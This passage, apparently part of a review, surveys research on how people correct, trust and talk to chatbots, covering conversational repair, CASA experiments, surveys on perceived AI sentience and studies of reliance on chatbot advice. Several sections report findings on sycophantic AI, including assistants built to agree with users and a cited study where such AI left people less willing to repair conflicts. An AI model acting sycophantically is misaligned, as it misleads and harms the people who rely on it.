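# How People Address, Trust and Correct Conversational AI That Lacks Subjective Experience

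## How does talking to a chatbot differ from talking to a person?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Today's widely used chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from vast collections of text to generate text. People write or speak to them much as they would to a colleague, for facts, drafts, advice or company. People commonly assume that chatbots have no subjective experience, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be one and that they feel neither pain nor pleasure.

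Suppose Dana is writing a company history with a colleague, Tom. Tom says the Lyon office opened in 2016. Dana knows it was 2018, waits a moment, and asks, "2016?" Tom answers, "Sorry, 2018," and they go on to the next office. That afternoon Dana has a chatbot draft the same page, and the draft also gives 2016. Dana types, "Wrong, it's 2018. Fix it." Within seconds, the chatbot apologizes and produces a new draft with the right year.

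Dana let Tom find the error himself but told the chatbot the answer. Both exchanges are invented, but sociologists and psychologists have studied conversations like the one with Tom for half a century, and their terms also help describe the one with the chatbot.

### Repair

Repair is what speakers do to deal with a problem in speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks gave the classic account in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), based on a large collection of taped everyday talk. They chose the word "repair" over "correction" because much of what they heard involved no mistake. Searching for a forgotten name counts as repair, as does redoing a phrase that had nothing audibly wrong with it. Speakers also sometimes leave plain errors unrepaired.

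A repair begins with a trouble source, the stretch of talk that somebody treats as a problem (Tom's "2016"). The initiation then marks it as a problem (Dana's "2016?"). The completion is the fix (Tom's "Sorry, 2018"), although repairs sometimes fail and the parties give up. One person can start a repair and another can complete it. In the recordings, a speaker starts a repair by searching for somebody's first name, and his listener completes it by supplying "Dan". In the earlier exchange, Dana started the repair as the listener and Tom, the speaker, completed it. Most people would call it correcting someone when the listener both spots the trouble and supplies the fix, which is rare in ordinary talk.

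Speakers usually fix problems in their own talk, partly because they get the first chances to do so. The first chance comes during the turn, where a cut-off word or an "uh" signals that a repair is coming. The second comes in the short gap after the turn. By the time the listener's turn arrives, the speaker has usually fixed the problem. Listeners also hold back. They seldom interrupt to correct, and they often let a brief silence run past the end of the turn, which gives the speaker extra time. When they do step in, they mostly just point to the problem, with "Huh?" or "Who?" or "All the what?" In one recording, Ken says he likes "that waider over there". Al asks, "Wait-er?" and Ken replies, "Waitress, sorry." Al evidently knew the right word but left Ken to say it.

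This is the preference for self-correction. "Preference" is a technical term here for how people organise their turns, whatever they privately want. Actions that run against the preference tend to come late and indirectly. Listeners who correct a speaker outright, for example, hedge the correction ("Quail, I think"), turn it into a question ("Y'mean narrow?") or pass it off as a joke. The person being corrected often hears disagreement as well as correction. Schegloff and colleagues explain that a listener who understood well enough to correct also understood well enough to reply, and would normally just reply, so stopping to correct makes an issue of the error.

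They noticed one apparent exception, though they had much less evidence for it than for their other claims. Parents seem to correct children outright fairly often, and people may do the same with anyone still learning to do something. Dana's "Wrong, it's 2018" would fit that pattern if users treat a chatbot as a partner that is not yet competent.

### Grounding, and what a correction costs

Repair deals with problems after they surface. Speakers also work continually to make sure they have understood each other, a process called grounding. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines it as the collective process by which people try to reach the mutual belief that the listener has understood the speaker well enough for the purpose at hand.

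On their account, each contribution to a conversation has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving some evidence of having understood. In their leading example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says, "Have a car?", he says, "Yeah," and she then answers no. Alan had uttered his question at the start, but he hadn't succeeded in asking it until this exchange established that Barbara understood it.

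People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than assuming it when nobody objects. A nod, an "uh huh" or steady attention can be enough, but a relevant reply is better because an answer that fits the question shows that the question was understood. How much evidence people want depends on what is at stake. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time, because a number that is nearly right is useless.

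Clark and Brennan add that people try to keep down the total effort that both parties spend, which gives a second reason for the preference for self-correction. A speaker who fixes a slip needs no extra turn, whereas a listener who fixes it uses a turn and still has to get the speaker to accept the change.

Mistakes and corrections also carry social risks. Clark and Brennan list looking foolish, illiterate or impolite among the consequences of a mistake. A correction from someone else draws attention to the mistake and may sound like the start of an argument. The person making the correction also risks being wrong or seeming pedantic. Dana kept these risks small by asking "2016?", which left open the possibility that Dana had misheard and let Tom correct the year himself.

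Dana's bluntness with the chatbot therefore has two possible explanations, and we can't tell from a blunt message alone which is right. Dana may think there is nobody to offend, or may be saving effort, since a hint could lead to another round of typing and waiting while the full correction takes only one message.

### What is different about a chatbot

Much of what restrains Dana with Tom is missing with a chatbot, or at least in doubt.

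- There may be no feelings to hurt. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) treats it as obvious that an insult does not hurt an AI assistant. Many people would agree, though the question is less settled than that.
- No reputation is at stake. Tom has a standing among colleagues, and Dana has to work with Tom next week. A chatbot has no standing at the office and no career to protect.
- Nobody can be certain that the exchange will leave a trace. Tom will remember it. A chatbot may draw on the whole conversation while it lasts and on none of it afterwards, or the service may store details and use them in later sessions. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes today's chatbots as personalised and "stateful", meaning that they carry information forward, unlike the computers in the early experiments.
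- The wording is fluent whatever the accuracy. People in trouble with a sentence tend to let it show, in the pauses and restarts that fill the 1977 recordings. An LLM can deliver a wrong year in the same clean prose as a right one.

That fluency also weakens a signal that grounding depends on. Between people, a fitting reply is good evidence of understanding. Developers train LLMs to give fitting replies almost every time, so a fitting reply from an LLM is weaker evidence. The apology Dana received was fitting, but it would have looked the same above a draft that still gave 2016, so Dana has to check the year in the draft.

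Dana spoke to Tom but typed to the chatbot, so some of the difference between the two conversations comes from the medium rather than the machine. Among the media Clark and Brennan compare, the closest to a typed chatbot session is keyboard teleconferencing, in which two people exchange messages on screens. They lose nods and tone of voice but can reread the last few messages. Pauses also matter less in some media than in others. A long silence across a table can seem like a reproach, while a day's delay in answering a letter goes unnoticed. To isolate the effect of the machine, a study has to compare typing to a program with typing to a person.

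### From ELIZA to "computers are social actors"

People responded socially to programs long before LLMs existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that searched a typed sentence for keywords and rearranged it by fixed rules. In its best-known version it imitated a psychotherapist, and a remark about the user's mother might produce a request to hear more about the family. ELIZA had no representation of what the words meant. Weizenbaum later recalled being disturbed when his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room.

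In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University developed a method for studying people's social responses to computers. As Oleksa (2026) describes it in *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis, researchers take a finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer that has some human characteristic, such as language, and test whether the finding still holds. The first paper, in 1994, reported five such studies. In one, people applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices. In another, they responded to the computer itself and not to an imagined programmer. The participants were experienced computer users who did not think the computer was a person. Nass and colleagues concluded that social responses to computers are automatic and not based on beliefs about the computer. This idea became known as "computers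 are social actors", or CASA.

The best-known of the experiments tested whether people are polite to computers. Reeves and Nass (1996) explain the idea by comparing it to a phone call. If a writer calls to ask how you liked her book, you will probably say it was fine, but you may be harsher if a stranger asks. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports two studies of 30 people each. Participants worked through a task on a computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it higher. Their ratings also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies, since honest opinions vary more. The results were the same in the first study, which used only text, and the second, in which the computer had a voice.

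The text version is the more striking of the two because the researchers had removed almost every human feature from it. It had no face or voice, called itself "this computer", never "I", and used no emotional language.

### The replication

Nobody directly repeated the politeness experiment for almost thirty years. Heyselaar (2023) then did so at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts, and reported the results in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. The computer presented 20 facts about American culture and then gave a 12-question test. Every participant received a score of eight out of twelve and messages in which the program praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the session on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "warm". Heyselaar dropped the paper questionnaire and compared only the two computer conditions.

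| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the two conditions | 20 | 132 |
| Mean rating, same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Mean rating, different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Spread of ratings, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Spread of ratings, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The replication did not find the effect. In the original, the choice of computer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in ratings, which is very large for a social experiment, and the replication would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size. It could have missed a small one, since its results are compatible with a difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

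Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology while it is new and stop once it is familiar. Looser replications with other devices have had mixed results. People responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. These dates are hard to reconcile with the theory, because the chatbot would have to have been familiar in 2003 and the talking navigation system still new two years later. There is also a risk of circular reasoning if a device is called "novel" because people responded to it socially.

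Heyselaar also raises a different explanation, that people now expect computers to share data. Participants may have assumed that the first computer would see what they typed on the second, and so been polite on both. The table gives this some support, since both groups in the replication scored about the same as the polite group in the original. But the two samples come from different countries and decades, so the match may be a coincidence. The original result, with ten people in each condition, could also have been largely luck.

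It is unclear what the failed replication means for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) cites it but still predicts that CASA will hold for them, because they are a newer technology and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. The second reason seems stronger, since novelty wears off and, according to Oleksa, almost 18 per cent of the world's working population used AI in early 2026. A program that writes "I" and answers whatever one types still gives much stronger social cues than the bare screen of the politeness experiment. *The User-In-Context Framework* adds that the classic studies typically observed a single session with a machine that followed fixed rules, whereas many people now return to the same chatbot repeatedly.

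Other experiments tested more directly whether people treat a computer as well as they treat a person. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had participants hold a typed conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies. They told some participants that the partner was a program and others that it was a person in the next room. According to the summary in *Social Computing*, people put significantly more into the relationship when they believed the partner was human. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) similarly found that participants did more to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer they believed was human. These findings do not contradict the politeness result, because that experiment compared computers only with each other. People may well show machines some courtesy but show each other more. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports that users of current AI similarly keep their softer phrasing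 for human partners.

### Whether there is anyone to offend

In *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, reports that most experts doubt that current AI systems are conscious, but far fewer hold firm views about future ones. Comșa thinks nobody can yet answer the question directly, because science has no accepted theory of consciousness even in humans. Whether a given system counts as conscious can depend on the theory used. According to computational functionalism, mental states are computational, so a machine could in principle have them. Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on non-computational features of living organisms, which would exclude today's AI.

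Asking a chatbot whether it has subjective experience does not help answer the question. LLMs learn from human writing, which is full of reports of inner life, so they can produce such reports whether or not they experience anything. Developers then train them how to answer this question. When Comșa asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026, it answered with a flat no, which Comșa attributes to that training rather than to self-examination. A yes would have been no better evidence. Comșa is agnostic about whether chatbots have subjective experience, which is compatible with thinking it unlikely.

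In one survey that Comșa cites, about a fifth of American adults judged that sentient AI already exists. Psychologists use the term mind attribution for judging that something has mental states, whether or not it does. People's beliefs about their conversation partner can change an exchange even when the words stay the same. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies in which 492 people went through a procedure for making friends quickly, by text. The replies were prepared in advance, some by human partners and some by an LLM. In the more emotional conversations, the LLM's replies created more closeness than the human ones, but only when the researchers had labelled their source as human.

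How people treat a chatbot can also differ from what they believe about it. The central claim of CASA is that people are polite to machines while denying that machines deserve politeness. Neither a "please" nor a curt message like Dana's is therefore good evidence of whether the user believes the chatbot has a mind.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, roughly the expectation that what it says will be right. Reliance is acting on what it says. Either can occur without the other. Dana might think the chatbot is generally accurate and still look up the year in the company records, or have little faith in it and use the draft anyway because the page is due at five.

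Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they have to observe what people do with an answer. Oleksa uses a common measure of reliance, the weight of advice. Participants give a judgement, receive advice from the chatbot and may then revise their judgement. The weight is the distance they moved divided by the distance between their first judgement and the advice. Someone who starts at 40, receives the advice "80" and moves to 50 has a weight of 0.25. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully.

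Over-reliance is acting on a system's output when the output is wrong. Oleksa uses the term more broadly, for accepting advice without being able or willing to judge how far it deserves trust. A user who blindly accepts an answer that happens to be right is over-relying only under the broader definition. The narrower definition is easier to test, provided that a correct answer exists. Oleksa's participants weighed moral dilemmas with no agreed solution, so their scores measure how far they followed the chatbot, but not whether they followed it too far. Where there is a correct answer, users can also err by rejecting correct advice.

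## Do people see a mind in a chatbot, and does that make them follow it?

Seventeen per cent of American adults think that some existing AI is sentient, meaning that it can feel, according to Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). The nonprofit research organisation has repeated its survey since 2021, most recently with 1,344 people in November 2026. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, the share was 18 per cent. The margin of error is about three points, so the arrival of chatbots in everyday life seems not to have changed the share. More people credited AI with emotions in 2023, soon after the first LLM chatbots launched, but that rise had disappeared by 2026. The "fifth of American adults" that Comșa cites comes from an earlier round of the same survey.

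*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in late 2024, 17 per cent of a representative sample said that sentient robots or AIs exist, 45 per cent said that they do not, and 38 per cent did not know. Among 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for studies, 11 per cent said yes and 64 per cent said no. The Prolific group had more experience of AI (64 per cent had held a conversation with a robot or AI, against 29 per cent of the representative sample), but neither that nor age, income or politics reliably explained why their attitudes differed. Psychologists recruit many of their participants through Prolific, including those in the two experiments that bear most directly on trust in LLMs. Those participants may therefore see less of a mind in a chatbot than the general public does.

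The answer also depends on how researchers ask. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans in the summer of 2024 to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (clearly some). About 43 per cent chose 1, so 57 per cent allowed at least some chance that ChatGPT is conscious. The 57 per cent includes people who chose ratings as low as 2, so it does not show that most participants believed ChatGPT is conscious. Half of the participants gave a rating of 6 or lower, and the mean was 21.5. Comșa mentions a study in which most participants granted some degree of consciousness even to a robot vacuum cleaner, which suggests that people readily choose a rating above the minimum on such scales.

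### Intelligence and experience

A single question about consciousness combines capacities that people judge separately, so psychologists ask about many mental capacities one at a time and look at which ratings rise and fall together. If people who rate a robot high on fear also tend to rate it high on pleasure, whatever they think of its memory, then fear and pleasure lie on one dimension and memory on another. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner described two such dimensions: experience, which covers sensations and emotions, and agency, which covers reasoning and planning. Colombatto and colleagues call agency "intelligence".

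Their participants rated ChatGPT, again from 1 to 100, on ten capacities related to intelligence, including memory, planning and reasoning, and ten related to experience, including happiness, fear and guilt. The mean rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Ratings of consciousness were associated mainly with ratings of experience and only weakly with ratings of intelligence. Someone like Dana can therefore believe that a chatbot remembers the conversation and plans its answer, and that telling it "Wrong, it's 2018" could not hurt it.

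People's ratings do not always separate thinking from feeling. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate LLMs on 40 capacities. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers called cognitive, emotional and physiological. Having thoughts, intentions and free will fell in the emotional group, although most people would call them thinking. People still rated LLMs much higher on cognitive capacities (4.6 on a seven-point scale) than on emotional ones (just under 1.8) or physiological ones (1.1).

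### What strengthens the impression

Chen and colleagues tested whether the way people talk about LLMs affects how much of a mind others see in them. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults, none of them AI specialists, to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how LLMs learn from data, and differed in only one part. In that part, the machine video explained how LLMs generate text, the tool video explained which tasks they suit, and the companion video described them as possible social partners with intentions of their own.

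| Capacities attributed to LLMs (seven-point scale) | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the ratings for both thinking and feeling by about half a point. The rise remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers were doing more than repeating what they had heard. The other two videos did not change how much of a mind people saw. Viewers of the companion video still rated LLMs near the bottom of the scale for emotions, and they did not trust LLMs more. Their mean trust in what LLMs produce was 4.3, compared with 4.8 among people who had watched the tool video, and the other two groups fell in between.

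Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, tested 1,530 American adults with an imitation LLM. They varied whether the program answered in text alone or in text with speech, and whether it called itself "I" or "the system". Speech made the program seem more human and its answers seem more accurate, but the word "I" had no consistent effect. Comșa suggests that a chatbot might do better to avoid "I" when a user asks whether it is conscious, because the word implies a self whose existence is in doubt. Avoiding the word would remove that inconsistency, but the study suggests it would do little to weaken the impression of a mind.

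Participants aged 18 to 26 found the program less competent, less human-like and less conscious than older participants did. They also trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate. Speech impressed every generation to a similar degree. Young adults were the most likely to check an answer about cooking against another source, but people aged 58 to 78 were the most likely to check one about medication or illness. Because the study compared generations at a single point in time, it can't show whether today's young adults will stay sceptical as they get older.

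The content of a chatbot's replies also affects how conscious it seems. Kang and Kim (2026), in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, summarise an earlier survey in which 123 South Korean adults read 99 passages of an AI's replies and judged how conscious it seemed. Researchers had coded each passage on eight features, including fluency, knowledge, emotion and reflection on its own thinking. Passages that contained self-reflection or emotion seemed more conscious. Passages that showed knowledge seemed less conscious, and Comșa suggests that a chatbot may know so much that it seems alien. Features that raised some respondents' ratings lowered those of others, and for 41 of the 123, the eight features did not reliably predict the ratings.

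One would expect chatbots sold as companions to reflect on themselves and use emotional language. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who often used companion apps such as Replika or Character.AI rated ChatGPT as more conscious, whereas frequent users of ordinary chatbots or voice assistants did not. Companion apps may teach their users to see minds in software, but it's equally possible that people who already do so are drawn to the apps.

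### Who sees a mind: evidence from simulated users

Researchers cannot assign people to be lonely or anxious, so Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, had language models play the users as well as the assistants. No human took part in any of the 23,400 conversations, so the results describe how language models behave when told to act like particular kinds of people.

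Each simulated user had a reason for starting the conversation and a few dull biographical facts, such as a payroll job at a hospital. Most also had one of 13 traits, for example extraversion or little knowledge of AI. Of the three assistant styles, one was neutral, one encouraged the user's independence, and one was sycophantic, meaning it had instructions to put the user's comfort first and go along with whatever the user said. Half of the assistants also had the user's biographical facts, as if from earlier sessions, but the users were not told this.

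Yan and colleagues then labelled every message for whether the writer treated either party as having a mind. A user who asked "What do you think?" or confided a secret was attributing a mind to the assistant. By this standard, about 34 per cent of users' messages did so. Two trained coders agreed closely on what counted, but they checked only 30 messages, and an automatic classifier labelled the rest.

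Nine of the 13 traits raised the share. Attachment anxiety, the fear of being rejected by people one is close to, raised it most, by 13 percentage points. Extraversion added 12 points and an unmet wish for company added 10. Knowing little about AI had a much smaller effect. These effects are partly due to the broad definition, since asking for a chatbot's view may just be a convenient way to ask for an assessment. When the researchers excluded such requests, the effects of attachment anxiety and extraversion fell by about half.

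Sycophantic assistants presented themselves as having a mind 15 percentage points more often than neutral ones did, but users were not noticeably more likely to attribute a mind to them. Memory had a small effect on this, about three percentage points on average. Some simulated users noticed that the assistant knew things they had never told it and asked how, which counts as attributing knowledge to it.

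These results may not hold for real people. Attachment anxiety added 24 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user but less than two when GPT-6.1 Sol did, and no trait had a reliable effect with all four models that played users. LLMs may also be too alike to stand in for a population. When Kang and Kim had nine models rate the passages from the Korean survey, 268 of 270 runs matched the same one of the seven groups found among the human respondents. The weak effect of sycophancy is especially uncertain, because Yan and colleagues mention another project that ran the same kind of study with both simulated and real users, and the AI's characteristics mattered much more to the real ones. Yan and colleagues present their own findings as hypotheses for research with people. The ones about attachment anxiety and the wish for company look the most promising, since they held with three of the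 four models.

### Does seeing a mind make people take advice?

Yan and colleagues open with the common argument that people who see a mind in an assistant trust it more, and so are more likely to rely on it too much and become emotionally dependent on it. Some research supports the first step. Colombatto and colleagues list studies in which people trusted robots, shopping chatbots and image classifiers more when they seemed more human. Other research found that passengers trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, even though these don't affect how well a car drives.

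Studies in which people trust a car with a name and a voice leave it unclear what produced the trust. The name and voice might make the car seem to have feelings, but they might equally make it seem more intelligent, which is an obvious reason to trust it. To separate the two explanations, Colombatto and colleagues measured how much intelligence and how much subjective experience the same people attributed to a chatbot, then observed whether those people took its advice.

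Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw an answer labelled as ChatGPT's and could keep their own or switch. The researchers had actually paired each participant with one of ten people who had taken the quiz earlier, and showed that person's answers. This let them control the advice, and it also meant that the advice was no better than the participants' own guesses, with both right a little over 62 per cent of the time.

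The advice contradicted the participant on about 15 of the 40 questions, and participants switched their answers on 58 per cent of those. Their scores did not improve, as expected given the quality of the advice. Half of the participants rated ChatGPT's mind before the quiz, and the other half did so afterwards. At the end, all participants said how much they trusted its advice on this task and in general.

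People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched to its answer more often. Among people who attributed equal intelligence to it, those who attributed more experience to it switched slightly less often. The link with experience is less certain because it only just reached conventional statistical significance (p = 0.042), although a separate Bayesian analysis gave it firmer support.

Ratings of consciousness were almost unrelated to switching, with a correlation of −0.10 (0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 50 times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one. The researchers could not tell whether the true correlation was zero or slightly negative. The Bayes factors are a better guide than p-values here because the researchers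 planned for 200 participants but recruited more when the first results were inconclusive.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the two dimensions cancel out. When people call a chatbot conscious, they partly mean that it thinks, which goes with taking its advice, and partly that it feels, which goes with ignoring it. Participants may have assumed that an emotional system would be moody or biased, and so a less reliable source of population figures, but this explanation is a guess.

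The questionnaire and quiz results differed. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but they were no more likely to take it. People who reported more general trust did switch more often, with a correlation of 0.41. Both correlations are weak enough that the one between perceived consciousness and switching can still be close to zero. The questionnaire alone would have supported the common argument and given the wrong picture of what participants did.

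### What the quiz leaves open

The study didn't assign participants their beliefs, so it can't show that seeing intelligence in ChatGPT caused people to follow it. Enthusiasm for AI could have caused both the high ratings and the switching. Taking a lot of advice could also have led people to rate ChatGPT as more intelligent, but the ratings were about the same whether people gave them before or after the quiz, which counts against this explanation.

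The quiz also measured reliance in general, whereas the common argument is about over-reliance. The analysis treated a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one. Participants had little chance to learn to tell good advice from bad, because they got feedback only on occasional attention checks and never on the population questions. People who happened to receive better advice were no more likely to accept it, and participants accepted advice about as often in the second half of the quiz as in the first.

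Two further features of the study limit how far the result extends. First, ChatGPT's supposed advice was only the name of a country. It had no voice, emotional language or self-reflection, so participants made their decisions without the cues that make a chatbot seem like somebody. Second, very few participants thought that ChatGPT had much of an inner life. Their mean rating for experience was 12, so the study provides little evidence about users who are convinced that a chatbot loves them.

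Chen and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect in a second study, with 604 new participants in August 2025. They again assigned the videos at random, and the companion video again led people to attribute more mind to LLMs. Participants also answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions, each after reading a reply of about 100 words from "Theta", an invented LLM. Half of the replies were wrong. Half of the replies contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned.

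Participants' answers matched Theta's 77 per cent of the time after the companion video, 75 per cent after the machine video, 74 per cent after the tool video and 76 per cent with no video. Differences that small could easily be chance. The companion video made people see more of a mind in LLMs, but it did not make them noticeably more likely to follow one. This may be because the video raised both attributed thinking and attributed feeling, and their effects on reliance cancelled out. But the video shifted beliefs only a little, and each percentage has a margin of error of about five points, so the study could also have missed a small effect.

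The measure was also less precise than the one in the population quiz. Participants saw Theta's reply before they answered, so a match could mean that they had followed Theta or that they would have chosen the same answer anyway. Some of Theta's wrong answers may have been popular misconceptions, which could explain why participants agreed with it at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

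The machine video had one effect, which was to widen the gap between how often people agreed with consistent replies and with replies that contradicted themselves. Participants overall agreed with consistent replies 85 per cent of the time and contradictory ones 62 per cent of the time. Among those who had watched the machine video, the figures were 87 and 57 per cent. Their agreement with consistent replies had not dropped, so the video does not seem to have made them suspicious of everything. It may have made them read more closely. If so, how people think about an LLM can affect how well they notice its mistakes even when, as here, it does not change their ratings of how much mind the LLM has.

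### Emotional support and personal advice

Geography questions are a poor guide to what happens when somebody asks a chatbot about a failing marriage, as Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge. People may consider a capacity for emotion irrelevant or even unhelpful in a source of facts but look for it in a source of comfort. The friendship experiments by Kleinert and colleagues also suggest this, since the LLM's advantage depended on its being labelled as human. However, those experiments measured closeness and did not test whether anyone took advice.

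More Americans think that chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think that they help, according to the Pew Research Center report *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026). People who use chatbots this way give a more favorable account. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 adults who already used generative AI for emotional support at least once a week. The participants kept diaries of these conversations for two weeks, shared some of the transcripts and then gave long interviews.

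Many were drawn to AI partly because it lacks a mind. Seventeen of the 24 felt safer with AI than with people, because it would not judge them or pass on what they said. One explained that "it can't form opinions about you". The population quiz did not measure this kind of trust. Believing that a chatbot has no mind can make people more willing to confide in it without making them more likely to trust its answers.

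Twenty-two of the same people described the chatbot in a mixture of human and mechanical terms. One said that AI did not really understand what people told it, but that it had come to feel like a friend, perhaps even a best friend, with no face, body or real emotions. Another thought that certain versions of the chatbot Claude actually cared about people. Seeing feelings in the chatbot or seeing none could lead people to confide in it, so a simple relation between attributed experience and trust is unlikely in this setting.

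Most participants described themselves as cautious. One said they took replies "with a grain of salt", and 21 of the 24 stressed that they controlled the conversation. Half worried that the AI was telling them what they wanted to hear. The population quiz is a reason to be wary of such statements, and Volpato and colleagues also have doubts. They think the AI's relentlessly positive and personal language discouraged users from remembering that it is a machine trained to converse. The sample also leaves out people who tried AI for comfort and gave up, as well as anyone taking medication for their mental health. Most participants were young and lived in the UK.

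Other research suggests that the answer depends on the user. Volpato and colleagues describe a study of people who used generative AI for help with social anxiety. People with severe problems came to trust it because it seemed empathetic and did not judge them, while its mistakes, poor memory and shallow grasp of their circumstances held back people with milder problems. Apparent warmth seems to have increased trust in the first group, whereas the link in the quiz was slightly negative. But the people most inclined to see a mind need not be the most trusting. Yan and colleagues cite a study in which people with more attachment anxiety trusted AI less, although that trait did more than any other to make simulated users treat the assistant as having a mind.

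People can also come to trust a chatbot on personal matters because it agrees with them. Yan and colleagues cite experiments, published in *Science* in 2026, in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic AI even though it left them less willing to repair their conflicts with others. After a quarrel with a friend, a user may be glad to read that the friend was in the wrong, and may act on it, without believing that the chatbot feels anything.

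## Do people write and speak differently to a chatbot?

Customers write less politely to a chatbot than to a human agent, but they give it just as much information. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that customers sent to human agents and to LLM assistants early in a conversation, while explaining what they needed. The LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. A positive figure in the table means messages to human agents scored higher.

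| Quality | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and formality | +14.5% | below 0.001 |
| Grammar | +5.3% | below 0.001 |
| Range of vocabulary | +1.4% | 0.038 |
| Informativeness | −0.5% | 0.54 |
| Clarity | −0.5% | 0.40 |
| Strength of emotion | −0.9% | 0.26 |

The differences in informativeness, clarity and emotion are small enough to be due to chance. To illustrate a terse style and a formal one, Zhang and Yu rewrite a request for help with a trip to Paris in two ways. The terse version is "paris next month. flights hotels?" and the formal one opens with "Good afternoon!" and ends with thanks. Real messages to chatbots and to people differ much less than these two examples do. If messages to the chatbots averaged 3 out of 5 for politeness, messages to people would average about 3.4.

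Politeness and formality share one scale, so a friendly but casual message could get a low score. The scores also depend on a model's judgement, and the data are private, so nobody outside the company can check them. Zhang and Yu did not randomly assign customers to chatbots or human agents, so those who reached a human may have had more serious problems or preferred to deal with a person. Zhang and Yu suspect that users see chatbots as less socially sensitive or less able to grasp nuance, but they did not ask users about this.

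Gnewuch and colleagues (2024), whose work Zhang and Yu summarise, come closer to isolating the effect of the partner. They studied a customer service chat run jointly by a bot and human agents, and compared customers who knew about the humans with customers who did not. Those who knew wrote longer messages and more complex sentences, mainly because they cared about the impression they made. This suggests that believing a person may be reading is enough to change how people write.

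Most messages to chatbots are neither courteous nor rude. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used a model to label the tone of 249,834 conversations from the website of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in April and May 2026. It labelled 81.5 per cent blunt, 11.6 per cent neutral, 5.6 per cent polite, 0.9 per cent rude and 0.4 per cent deferential. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, asked 146 people to plan trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with LLM assistants. Of the 2,124 conversations, 95 per cent were neutral, just under 5 per cent were polite and three were impolite.

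Wang and colleagues had no "blunt" category, which probably explains why they counted so many more conversations as neutral. In both studies, about one conversation in twenty was polite and fewer than one in a hundred was rude. Neither study compared these conversations with ones between people, and coworkers can be just as blunt with each other in a work chat.

Wang and colleagues also had LLMs play the user in similar planning tasks, and these simulated users were polite in 99.8 per cent of conversations. This is another reason to be cautious about studies with simulated users, such as Yan and colleagues' study.

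### Matching the partner's words

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's wording, mostly without noticing. Linguists call such adjustment accommodation, or convergence when a speaker moves towards the partner's style. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) found that users converge on ChatGPT's wording about as much as people converge on each other's.

Blevins measured convergence one feature at a time. A feature might be a type of word, such as negations ("no", "not"), or a particular noun. The score compares how often a writer uses the feature just after the partner has used it with how often the writer uses it overall:

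convergence = P(reply has the feature, given that the partner's message had it) − P(reply has the feature)

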